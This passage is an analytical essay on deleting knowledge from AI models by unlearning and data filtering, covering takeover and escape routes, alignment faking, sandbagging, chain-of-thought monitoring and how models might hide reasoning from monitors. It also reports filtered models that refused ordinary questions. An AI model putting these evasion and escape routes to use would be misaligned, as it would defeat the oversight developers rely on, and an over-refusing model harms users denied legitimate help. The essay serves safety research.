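Computer security researchers have studied a version of this problem in depth. An attack graph maps every way an intruder could reach some goal on a network. Each point is a state of the network, and each arrow is usually a single exploit that changes one state into another. An exploit has preconditions, such as a certain program running on the target machine, and effects, such as more privileges for the intruder. Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, generated such graphs automatically and looked for the smallest set of exploits whose removal would cut every path to the goal.

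In their main example, an intruder outside a small network wants full control of a machine that runs a database. Three exploits in sequence are enough. The intruder makes the machine accept logins without a password, logs in as an ordinary user, and then uses a flaw in another program to gain full control. But a detection system watches the traffic from outside and would notice the login. A fourth exploit avoids this by giving the intruder control of a neighbouring machine, from which they can log in over an unmonitored connection.

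If the defenders remove the fourth exploit, the intruder can still take over the database machine, but only by setting off the alarm. The other three exploits are shared requirements, meaning that every path uses all three, so removing any one of them stops the intruder from succeeding.

Removing the fourth exploit pushed the intruder towards a route that was easier to detect. Barez and colleagues fear that unlearning could do the reverse. Deleting knowledge from an AI could push it towards a route that is easier or harder to detect, depending on which of the remaining routes somebody is watching. A deletion that leaves a route open may still be useful if the developers can monitor that route well.

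In larger networks it is hard to see which exploits to remove. Let $R_i$ now stand for the set of exploits used on path $i$. A set $D$ cuts every path exactly when

$$D \cap R_i \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Finding the smallest such $D$ is the minimum hitting set problem. It is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Even twenty steps, each of which an intruder can take or skip, allow more than a million combinations. When Jha and colleagues added two machines, four exploits and some further details to their example, the graph grew to 5,948 states and 68,364 arrows.

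An approximate answer is easier to find. The defenders remove the exploit that appears in the most combinations, then repeat this with the remaining combinations until none are left. If no exploit appears in more than 100 combinations, the set of removed exploits is at most about 5.2 times as large as the smallest possible set. Anyone who has the graph can also easily check a proposed set by deleting the arrows for its exploits and seeing whether the intruder can still reach the goal.

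The same method applies to deletion, with pieces of knowledge in place of exploits. The minimal sets of family facts described earlier have the same structure, except that they block chains of inference instead of attacks. But a developer would want to consider how useful each piece of knowledge is as well as how many are deleted, since ten obscure facts may be a smaller loss than one subject that half of the model's users need.

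The main obstacle is building a complete graph. Jha and colleagues prove that theirs contains every attack possible in their model of the network, which they could write down because it had only a few machines and a short list of exploits. Nobody can write down such a model for an AI acting in the real world. Even if developers cut every route they know about, the AI may still have one they never imagined. Patches face the same difficulty in a rich domain.

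Deleting knowledge that many routes require, such as all of virology, can block some routes that nobody has thought of. But to rely on this for every route to an end, developers would need a good reason to believe that every route requires the deleted knowledge, and failing to think of a counterexample is a weak reason.

### How many routes are there?

Sotala argues that there are many routes to disaster. He was responding partly to critics of the standard story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. The critics correctly objected that such a specific story depends on many details. He answers that disaster doesn't depend on that story, because several different things might happen and any of them could be bad enough.

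According to Sotala, an AI may need only what he calls crucial capabilities to be dangerous, and doesn't have to be better than humans at everything. He discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and expects there are others, including some nobody knows about yet. If any one of these could make an AI dangerous by itself, deleting its knowledge of biology would leave at least two that still could.

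He also lists several ways an AI could gain the freedom to act. It might escape through a technical weakness or by manipulating people. Its owners might also release it voluntarily because they want to keep up with competitors, trust it, or think that confining it is wrong. In another scenario, the AI stays officially confined and only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it, and in practice the AI runs the company.

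The adviser's route is particularly hard to block by deleting capabilities, because it requires no knowledge that anyone would think of removing. The AI gets its power by being good at business strategy, which is what the company wanted it for. The same is true of Sotala's scenario of a gradual takeover, in which companies and governments hand over one function after another because the AIs perform well.

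Deletion could still reduce the danger when many other routes remain, because some of them could be very unlikely to succeed. Sotala's summary gives no probabilities. Suppose deletion removed an AI's only good route and left ten others, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. Its best single chance would be 1 per cent, and if it could try all ten independently, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 10 per cent. Some routes also depend on the state of the world. Sotala notes that the skill in biological warfare an AI would need to be dangerous depends on the world's defences, so defenders can make that route harder without changing the AI.

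The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his book *Superintelligence* that an AI can use some abilities to acquire others. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, he names six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. For instance, an AI that was very good at AI research but poor with people could build itself better social skills.

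The notes extend this to other combinations. An AI skilled at manipulation could get human researchers to improve it, and one that could hack or trade successfully could get enough money to pay for what it lacked. As the same reading group summarizes in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom makes a related distinction between the direct and indirect reach of different kinds of superintelligence. Each kind is good at different tasks at first, but could eventually create the others, so indirectly they can all do the same things.

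Deleting a subject from an AI's knowledge reduces what it can do by itself, but may hardly change what it can do through others, because the knowledge still exists elsewhere. An AI that knows no virology but has money could hire a virologist, perhaps without revealing what the work was for. It could also ask another company's model that had been trained on unfiltered data. Either way, it would not have to understand the answer well enough to do the work itself. Getting others to act for it requires a different kind of knowledge, mainly about people.

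This is difficult because the AI has to find somebody competent, judge the results without much understanding of the subject, and avoid arousing suspicion. Each step gives people a chance to notice what it is doing. Bostrom was also writing about abilities far beyond those of other agents, so his argument applies more to a superintelligent AI than to one roughly as capable as a skilled human.

### What might every route need?

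When an end is narrow, it may be easy to name something that every route to it requires. An AI trying to start an epidemic would need knowledge of microbiology, or help from somebody who had it. Developers can remove most of that knowledge from a model that isn't meant for biological work without making the model useless.

The various ways of escaping human control have no such subject in common. Some don't need social manipulation, although Sotala lists it as both a crucial capability and a means of escape, and Bostrom includes it among his superpowers. Manipulation also depends on understanding people, which an AI has to do quite well to teach, negotiate or answer a worried patient. Nearly every route requires planning, but so does nearly every job that developers want an AI to do.

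It would also be hard to know what to delete. According to Barez and colleagues, the effect of particular training examples is easiest to remove, general knowledge spread over many examples is harder, and knowledge whose danger depends on the context or on its combination with other abilities is hardest. Developers can leave out the documents that teach virology, but they can't do the same for planning, because no separate set of documents teaches it.

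Knowledge of the AI's own situation looks more promising. Barez and colleagues discuss how a misaligned model might use it to exploit the known biases of the people who rate its answers, or to plant security flaws in users' code so that it could later copy itself out. The model could also pretend during training to share its developers' aims, so that they wouldn't change its own. These strategies are quite different, but they all depend on knowing something about how developers train, test or deploy the model. Barez and colleagues suggest that new unlearning methods could remove or alter this knowledge, to prevent such behaviour and to reveal how the model behaves without the knowledge.

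Many useful systems could do without most of this knowledge. A model that answers questions about tax law doesn't need to know how its developer tests for deception. But a model that helps with AI research needs to know a good deal about training and testing, and will learn more as it works. An agent that operates a computer needs to know what tools and permissions it has, and could infer something from them about who is supervising it. So the systems that could most easily do without this knowledge are probably not the ones that would be most dangerous if misaligned.

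Removing knowledge a model needs for harmful routes can also weaken defences against those routes. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognize and avoid similar ones. If developers use such a model to write software, it may leave flaws in the code, possibly including code they rely on to contain other AIs.

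## Deciding what to delete

Before developers can delete anything, someone has to write a blacklist of what to remove, and everything not on it stays in the model. Yudkowsky's programmers also had a blacklist, which kept growing because each entry covered only the plans they had thought of so far. A developer who deletes virology this year may learn next year that a model can do serious harm with a branch of chemistry that nobody listed.

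Barez and colleagues expect developers to revise their unlearning targets as they discover new forms that a harmful capability can take. They too compare this to reinforcement learning, where designers often have to revise a reward function because agents find unexpected ways to exploit it.

Proposals for what to delete already go well beyond weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report an experiment at Anthropic that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also suggest removing AI research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to scheme, deceive or commit sabotage. Rathi and Radford mention information about honeypots, which are tempting situations that developers set up to catch a misbehaving model.

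If developers unlearn one subject after another, each round starts with a model that earlier rounds have already damaged, so Barez and colleagues ask whether it would be better to collect requests and carry them out together. Filtering a new subject out of the training data does nothing to a model that has already finished training, so developers have to train another one or fall back on unlearning.

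### Gaps that nobody chose

A gap in a filter is usually less serious than a gap in a patch. Suppose a patch penalises 99 per cent of an AI's possible bad plans. The AI picks the best plan that escapes the penalty, so the remaining 1 per cent may be all it needs. If a filter catches 99 per cent of the documents about virology, the model still trains on the other 1 per cent, but those documents got through because the classifier made mistakes, not because anything selected them for usefulness. Unless somebody writes documents to get past the filter, many of those that get through will probably be of little help.

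This advantage applies only within a listed subject. If the list omits a subject, the model learns all of it, and a misaligned AI can search that knowledge for a way to achieve its goal.

Knowledge of a subject is also easier to test than a value. Developers can give a model a virology exam and see whether it does better than chance, but they have no comparable test of whether a goal excludes everything of low value.

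But even a well-defined subject is only a proxy for what developers want to remove. Rathi and Radford's classifier identifies text about medicine, but ideally they would remove the text that makes a model better at medicine. The two are usually the same, though some of the text that helps may not look medical at all. A filter can also miss short passages that matter. The early language model GPT-2 learned some French from occasional French phrases in English documents, and a filter that classified each document as a whole would probably have kept those documents.

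### Where developers draw the line

O'Brien and colleagues started with a blacklist of key terms, such as "pathogen", which a language model extracted from the 24,453 documents that accompany WMDP's biology questions. A text search then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stronger filter removed every flagged document. The weaker one did the same for most of the training, but in the last stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let some back in. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used for training.

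O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien's classifier catches 98 per cent of hazardous biology documents, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous.

Deleting text in smaller units allows a more precise boundary between what is removed and what is kept. When Rathi and Radford removed medical words from the training data, their largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. But when they flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective.

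They found that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if developers set it to remove anything remotely suspicious and then train a large enough model. The filter removes nearly all the unwanted text and much of the useful text, but a large model can learn a lot from the useful text that remains. But more aggressive filters also made the models worse at everything else.

### Anthropic's weapons filter

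Chen and colleagues first compared several kinds of classifier. One was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of the forbidden content, and another was a much smaller model trained on labelled examples. A third compared how predictable each document was to an ordinary model and to one specialized in weapons, on the theory that harmful text would be unusually predictable to the specialized model. They also tried a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, and a search for the names of particular hazards.

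They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they generated some. Claude answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce the harmless documents, and a version without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. They then compared the classifiers, apart from the name search, by their F1 scores. If $TP$ is the number of harmful documents caught, $FP$ the number of harmless ones wrongly flagged and $FN$ the number of harmful ones missed, then

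$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

A perfect classifier scores 1. Claude with the written description scored 0.96, and the small trained model scored 0.94. The score penalizes a wrongly flagged document as heavily as a missed one, which a safety team may not want. O'Brien's classifier misses very little but would score only about 0.61 on the figures above.

Claude was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the researchers used the small model, alone or combined with another method. Adding the name search did not consistently improve the results. Adding Claude as a second step made the filter useless, and models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed too much from the generated ones. They also think harm may be too subtle to define in a short written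 instruction and easier to learn from labelled examples. This gives some support to Armstrong's idea of learning the rule behind a set of prohibitions, although here the classifier applied the rule to documents, not to its own actions.

They chose the small model alone. It gave each document a score for harmfulness, and the researchers could remove more or less by moving the threshold. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and topped up the filtered set so that both had the same number of examples. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25, so the share of the original advantage that survived was

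$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.67.$$

The filter therefore removed about a third of the knowledge that the test could detect. Each score had a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the share removed could plausibly have been from about 25 to 40 per cent. At this threshold the researchers found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or natural science.

This is a modest result. The unfiltered model knew so little about the subject that the experiment could not show how the filter would work on a model that knew a lot. The researchers also read samples of the flagged documents and judged that the filter had flagged them correctly, but they could not learn from these samples how many harmful documents it had missed. O'Brien and colleagues brought their models' scores close to chance with a cruder filter, though they used different models and harder versions of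 the questions.

### Confining a subject to part of the network

Shilov and colleagues try to reduce the effect of missed documents with Selective Gradient Masking, which keeps every document in the training data but controls where the model stores what it learns from each one. Before training starts, they reserve a small share of the parameters in every layer, $\theta_F$, for the unwanted subject. The remaining parameters are $\theta_R$.

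If a document is labelled as belonging to the subject, the training step may change only the reserved part, so the update $(\nabla\theta_F, \nabla\theta_R)$ becomes

$$(\nabla\theta_F,\; 0).$$

If a document is clearly about something else, the model processes it with $\theta_F$ switched off and so learns to work without those parameters. Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developers set $\theta_F$ to zero.

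Suppose biology is the unwanted subject and an article on enzymes ends up in the unlabelled text. By then the reserved parameters have specialized in biology, so the model uses them to process the article and stores much of what it learns there. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption, and they found signs of it when they measured which parameters changed most in response to each kind of text. Deleting the reserved parameters later also removes what they absorbed from the article.

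They tested it on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. Leakage from the unlabelled text also decreased as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

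Biology was a harder test than Spanish, which is easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and compared their method with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, while the strict one also removed those classified as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment.

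Their method left the model worse at biology than either filter did, even among models equally good on general topics. The model also kept some of the knowledge of medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed. The method withstood retraining about as well as strict filtering, but needed 5 or 6 per cent more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same level on general topics.

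These results come from very small models, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. The method requires developers to choose which subject to remove before training begins. It can compensate for careless labelling, but not for developers failing to list a subject they should have included.

### The price of a wide boundary

Developers who draw the boundary wider are less likely to miss something, but they lose more useful knowledge. In Anthropic's experiment, an overly aggressive filter hurt performance in natural science most. The strict Wikipedia filter made the model worse at medicine and chemistry, subjects many users would want. Much of the knowledge near the boundary is dual-use, meaning it serves both harmful and beneficial purposes. Barez and colleagues give the example of detailed information about software vulnerabilities, which security professionals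 need and attackers can exploit.

Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. They think a developer could make the complete model fairly efficiently by adding the missing material to the filtered one, without training a second model from scratch. Offering separate models would help against malicious users, but the complete model could itself be misaligned.

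Deleting a wide range of knowledge can also create blind spots, as in the earlier example of a model that writes insecure code because it doesn't recognize the flaws. Barez and colleagues conclude that reliable safeguards may require keeping some of the knowledge that developers want to remove.

Rathi and Radford's word-filtered models could still learn to decline medical questions, but a model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also poor at telling medical fields apart, so developers would probably struggle to make them decline questions about only one field.

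Declining a question is also easier than noticing a hazard in the middle of another task. A model that doesn't know that mixing bleach and ammonia produces a poisonous gas can still learn to refuse questions about poisonous gases. But when somebody asks how to clean a bathroom, it may recommend mixing the two. Developers could use a second model that has the missing knowledge to check the first one's answers, but they would then have to trust the second model.

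In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger makes exceptions for AIs that work on cybersecurity or on making monitors harder to fool, which would keep the knowledge they need. These exceptions protect useful work, but each one leaves another system with dangerous knowledge.

### Listing what is allowed

The alternative is a whitelist, which includes only what is allowed. Yudkowsky recommends this on Arbital for strategies and for the ways an AI may carry out its goals. In a footnote, Roger suggests something similar for knowledge, where developers would train a minimal base model without specialized knowledge and then improve its abilities in a few chosen domains.

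A whitelist would exclude subjects that nobody thought about, which a blacklist leaves in. It would also make mistakes easier to discover. If developers wrongly exclude a harmless subject, users will complain that the model is bad at it, whereas a dangerous subject missing from a blacklist may go unnoticed until the model uses it.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to such a system. The network has a core that is always active and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for a company's private code. Text on each subject trains that subject's module and sometimes the core. Developers can then switch on only the modules a job requires, following the security principle of least privilege, that nobody should have more access than their task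 requires.

Four modules give $2^4 = 16$ possible combinations from one training run. In models of 800 million parameters, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering out its subject, and switching on all four did not make any of them noticeably worse. The method also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, the models predicted text on switched-off subjects about as well as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent of its training. With filtering, the figure was 85 per cent. Part of the remaining 60 per cent reflects general knowledge of how language works, which small models spend much of their training learning and which also helps them predict text about virology.

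Roland and colleagues also tested a method very close to Roger's proposal. They trained a model on the core data alone, then added each subject through an adapter, a small set of extra weights. A single active adapter worked about as well as a module, but performance generally fell when several were active at once. Both methods performed close to filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and removal was more effective in larger models. The researchers don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

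However, only the four modules work like a whitelist. The core trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, a hundred times as much as all the modules together. The researchers kept the four subjects out of the core's training data and let in nearly everything else, so they were still using a blacklist for most of the model's knowledge.

A minimal base model would need a much more selective core, and it is unclear how small that core could be. The model has to be able to read, reason and plan before it can use a specialized subject well. Today's models acquire those abilities from huge amounts of varied text, which also describes how people deceive, persuade and gain power over one another. Developers could try to approve every source, but excluding most of this text might leave them with a model that reasons badly.

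A model that reasons well can also combine approved subjects in ways that nobody approved. If developers approve ten subjects separately, there are still

$$2^{10} - 10 - 1 = 1013$$

combinations of two or more, and some of these may make possible what no single subject does. Roland and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. When a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, a clean separation may be impossible by any method.

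Yudkowsky's whitelist would restrict what the AI does, while Roger's would restrict only what it knows. Roger acknowledges that an AI could still misuse the knowledge it is allowed to keep. For example, a model that helps students with hacking exercises needs skills that would also help a criminal, and a misaligned model could use them itself. A whitelist of knowledge would protect best when the job is narrow, because a general research assistant would need to know so many subjects that the list would exclude very little.

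## What incomplete removal is worth against a misaligned AI

No list of deletions will be complete, and a capable AI may regain some of what its developers remove or find a route that doesn't need it. Deletion can still help if the substitute is worse, slower or easier to notice. The model with made-up numbers combined delay and the risk of discovery into a single penalty, $r$. Separating them is useful because the value of each depends on what else the developers do.

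### A harder takeover for early systems

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger argues that ignorance would hinder early transformative AIs, roughly the first systems that are both very useful and very dangerous. An AI that knows no biology would struggle to threaten people with a bioweapon. An AI would also have trouble planning a takeover if it had never read a description of one and didn't know what was happening outside the company that ran it. It might not know what countermeasures people had prepared, or even which of its own thoughts they could read.

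Roger also likes deletion because developers can check whether it worked. A model that fails a virology exam may lack the knowledge, or it may be failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. He expects the test he and Deeb devised to be fairly robust to sandbagging, because the retraining it involves should make the model answer as well as it can.

A delay is worth more if somebody is looking for trouble in the meantime. Suppose an AI is working on a plan to escape its developers' control, and they have a 2 per cent chance of noticing on any given day. It gets through $T$ days unnoticed with probability

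$$0.98^T.$$

If the plan takes 10 days, that probability is about 0.82. If missing knowledge stretches the plan to 60 days, it falls to about 0.30. If nobody is looking, the missing knowledge only delays the AI's success by 50 days. That delay might still matter if the developers used it to replace the AI with a safer one.

A system that could fill the same gap in an hour would lose almost nothing, and Roger doesn't extend his claim to radically superintelligent AIs. He also assumes that AIs become dangerous without a radical change in how developers build them. His claim therefore covers a limited period of unknown length. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that on the current path the next few years will probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones. Even a short period could be worth protecting if developers used it to get AIs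 to help with alignment research, as Pachocki hopes to do.

O'Brien has argued that other simple measures like filtering probably exist, and that together they could provide some safety. He was particularly interested in removing knowledge of offensive hacking while keeping ordinary programming skills, because many proposals for controlling an untrusted AI depend on computer security. He thought this might be difficult, but he had thought the same about biology.

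Modest safeguards do add up if they fail independently. Four that each stop 40 per cent of attempts would together let through

$$0.6^4 \approx 0.13.$$

But if two of the four depended on the AI not knowing virology, a single good textbook could defeat both. It is therefore better to combine deletion with a safeguard that doesn't depend on the AI's ignorance, such as monitoring, than with a second deletion from the same field.

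### Reasoning that people can read

Today's reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can use another model to check it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Roger, Pachocki and many others, calls this monitoring promising but imperfect, since it misses some misbehaviour.

Deletion could make such monitoring more useful. A model that remembers a dangerous procedure can write it down directly, but one that has to work it out will probably need many steps, which a monitor can read. In an online discussion of Lee and colleagues' distillation method, one person argued that unlearning might not stop a very capable system from re-deriving what it had lost, but would probably force it to reason for longer and more explicitly, giving developers more chances to intervene.

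The reader replied with the argument about patches. If developers keep stopping runs when a monitor catches the model re-deriving forbidden knowledge, the reader said, they eventually create pressure for an instance that escapes notice, possibly by luck. The reader concluded that developers also need other defences. The other person didn't see how stopping runs could create such pressure unless the developers used the stops as a signal for optimizing the model.

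### Where the pressure could come from

Luck is enough for something to get through eventually. Suppose the monitor catches each attempt with probability 0.99, independently of the others. After 100 attempts, the chance that it has missed at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

But the model hasn't become any better at escaping notice, because the hundredth attempt has the same 1 per cent chance as the first. On average, the developers would catch 99 attempts before they missed one. If they kept running the same model after catching the first few dozen, the eventual miss would be mostly the developers' fault. The calculation overstates how well monitoring works if the monitor's mistakes are systematic, since a monitor that misses one kind of attempt may miss it every time.

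The reply is right about deployed models, because stopping a run doesn't change the model's weights, but it doesn't hold if the developers stop runs during training. In reinforcement learning, a stopped attempt would normally earn no reward, so training would favour attempts that nobody stopped, even if nobody meant to grade the reasoning. Discarding the stopped attempts wouldn't solve the problem, because successful attempts that the monitor missed would still earn a reward.

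Developers know about this danger and try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward, but they have sometimes failed. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that the company accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during part of their training. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time.

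*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, also assessed OpenAI's evidence. It mostly agreed with OpenAI, and said the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the accident had caused. But a weak effect could still matter in a very large training run. If a model mentioned misaligned goals in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and lost reward only in those, it might learn to stop mentioning such goals while OpenAI's general measure of monitorability stayed the same. Redwood put the chance that the accident had suppressed such warning signs at perhaps 3 per cent.

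The review also describes less direct feedback. Training a model on its final answers can change how it reasons, and a new model trained on an older one's outputs may inherit its habits. So the reply's condition, that stopping a run must not feed back into training, is much harder to meet than it sounds.

Developers can also create pressure by choosing which models to keep. Suppose that 75 per cent of the versions a developer might release never re-derive deleted knowledge, 20 per cent do so visibly and 5 per cent do so unnoticed. If the developer rejects every version that it catches, the share of the unnoticed kind among the rest becomes

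$$\frac{5}{75 + 5} = 6.25 \text{ per cent}.$$

This happens even if the monitor's findings never enter training. The developer is right to reject the versions the monitor catches, and one round of selection has little effect. Picking one version out of 16 is equivalent to making four yes-or-no choices, which is far less selection than a training run applies. But developers also reuse the methods and data that seemed to work when they build the next model. If those tend to produce versions the monitor misses, the share of such versions could grow with each generation, and a lack of alarms would become weaker evidence of safety.

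Competition between developers can make models' reasoning harder to read even when no monitor is involved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model uses looped Transformers, which pass a model's internal activity through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy the design and take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, said others might do this even if OpenAI didn't. Developers would then be selecting for efficiency, and less readable reasoning would be a side effect.

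Finally, an AI might respond to monitoring without any change to its weights. The AI in the happiness story needed no further training to switch to cocaine. A misaligned AI that knew its developers would stop it if they saw it re-deriving virology would have a reason to hide that work from the first attempt. This argument is closer to Yudkowsky's original than the evolutionary version in the discussion is, and the reply doesn't address it. However, it applies only if the AI knows about the monitoring and can do the necessary reasoning where the monitor won't see it.

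### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026 OpenAI was still fairly confident that models couldn't do this, as the title of its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* suggests. Its position had changed by September, when it released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there.

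OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models complied when told to make their reasoning take a particular form. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time and Sol 16.1 per cent. In ordinary tests, where nobody encouraged the model to evade monitoring, most of the decline in monitorability came from Astra writing less. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and the gap between the two models narrowed as the reasoning got longer.

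That supports the argument that deletion forces an AI to work visibly. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task depends on inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk of evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. But an AI re-deriving a large and difficult subject today would probably still have to write a lot down.

However, Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. According to the system card, evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks a model can do this way may have grown about tenfold. Deletion therefore gives developers less visibility when the missing knowledge is only a few steps away from what the model still knows. This matters most for subjects such as known classes of software vulnerability, which Roger would delete on the assumption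 that somebody was reading the model's reasoning.

Virology depends less on that assumption, because an AI can't get the missing observations by thinking. It would have to search for documents, order materials or ask for experiments, and people can monitor those actions. In OpenAI's standard tests, a monitor given only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, although some of the improvement came from flaws in particular tests. OpenAI expects action monitoring to catch many severe forms of misbehaviour, but not subtle ones, such as deliberately doing poor research.

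The findings also weaken the claim that pressure must come from feedback on the reasoning. Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, yet OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't significantly grade that reasoning directly. This control increased together with Astra's ability to do tasks without written reasoning, and OpenAI is still investigating the cause. Ordinary capability gains may therefore be enough to help a model control its reasoning. This is evidence of what Astra can do, mostly when instructed, and doesn't show that it wants to evade monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra respected security restrictions more often than Sol did.

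Pachocki explains that OpenAI expected the method to last because training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning if developers reward only the results. He still accepts this, but says OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Besides the two changes measured in Astra, he points out that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers often have to supervise those messages. He hopes that combining this monitoring with direct readings of a model's internal activity will help. If it does, developers might also catch re-derivation that the model never writes down.

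### Knowledge about AI itself

Whether an AI tries to avoid its monitors depends partly on whether it knows they exist. In *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposes withholding knowledge that would help an AI deceive the people who train it, including the knowledge that it is monitored. He made the proposal before most of the filtering experiments.

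Such an AI has to understand that it is a model in training, that its goals differ from its developers' goals, and that they would probably switch it off or change it if they found out. It also has to know what they consider good behaviour and be able to tell a test from real use. If they inspect its internal activity, it needs to know roughly how that inspection works. It has to get all this right the first time. Millidge thinks an AI could work out some of these facts from a large part of the Internet, but almost certainly not from scratch. He guesses that even a crude filter that removed the main alignment forums and the machine-learning papers on a large preprint server would catch about 80 per cent of the relevant material.

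He considers several objections. Developers who want an AI to help with alignment research can't keep it ignorant of the field, so he suggests training it without this material, checking that it is safe, and then teaching it the subject under close supervision. Even then, he would withhold the exact procedures that developers use to test it. He doubts that the filter would much harm general ability, at least if it removed only the forums, since they are a tiny part of the training data. A superintelligent AI might infer whatever was missing, but he thinks the measure takes little enough effort to be worth trying anyway.

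His plan for research assistants has a weakness. A model that passes safety checks while knowing nothing about them might behave differently once it learns about them. The developers would have to test it again, and by then it would have the knowledge they had tried to keep from it.

One commenter thought removing whole sites was too crude to do much good, and suggested using a language model to find text on narrow topics, such as how developers will test AIs for deception. That would spare more useful material.

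### Filtering that changes what a model does

We have so far assumed that deletion shrinks an AI's strategy space $S$ and leaves its utility function $U$ unchanged. That is reasonable for virology, but text about AI also describes how AIs behave, and a model trained on it may come to behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each.

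One model was trained on ordinary data. For the second, a filter used a list of terms to remove general discussion of AI and unflattering accounts of non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the main training data, and repeats of other documents replaced the missing ones. The remaining two models were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents. One model's artificial documents described AIs that behaved badly in important situations, and the other's described AIs that behaved well.

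They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the artificial documents covered situations like these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and no artificial documents were based on them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before the models had any training as assistants.

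| Training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

Filtering therefore changed the model's choices as well as its knowledge. The scenarios spelled out both actions, so the filtered model can't have avoided the misaligned one because it failed to think of it. But it may have been worse at recognising why that action would be useful, which would also be a lack of knowledge. Picking at random would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model had almost no preference.

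Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as adding good ones alone. The difference persisted after all the models had the same assistant training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples then chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Adding good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points, and filtering out bad ones lowered them by about 1.

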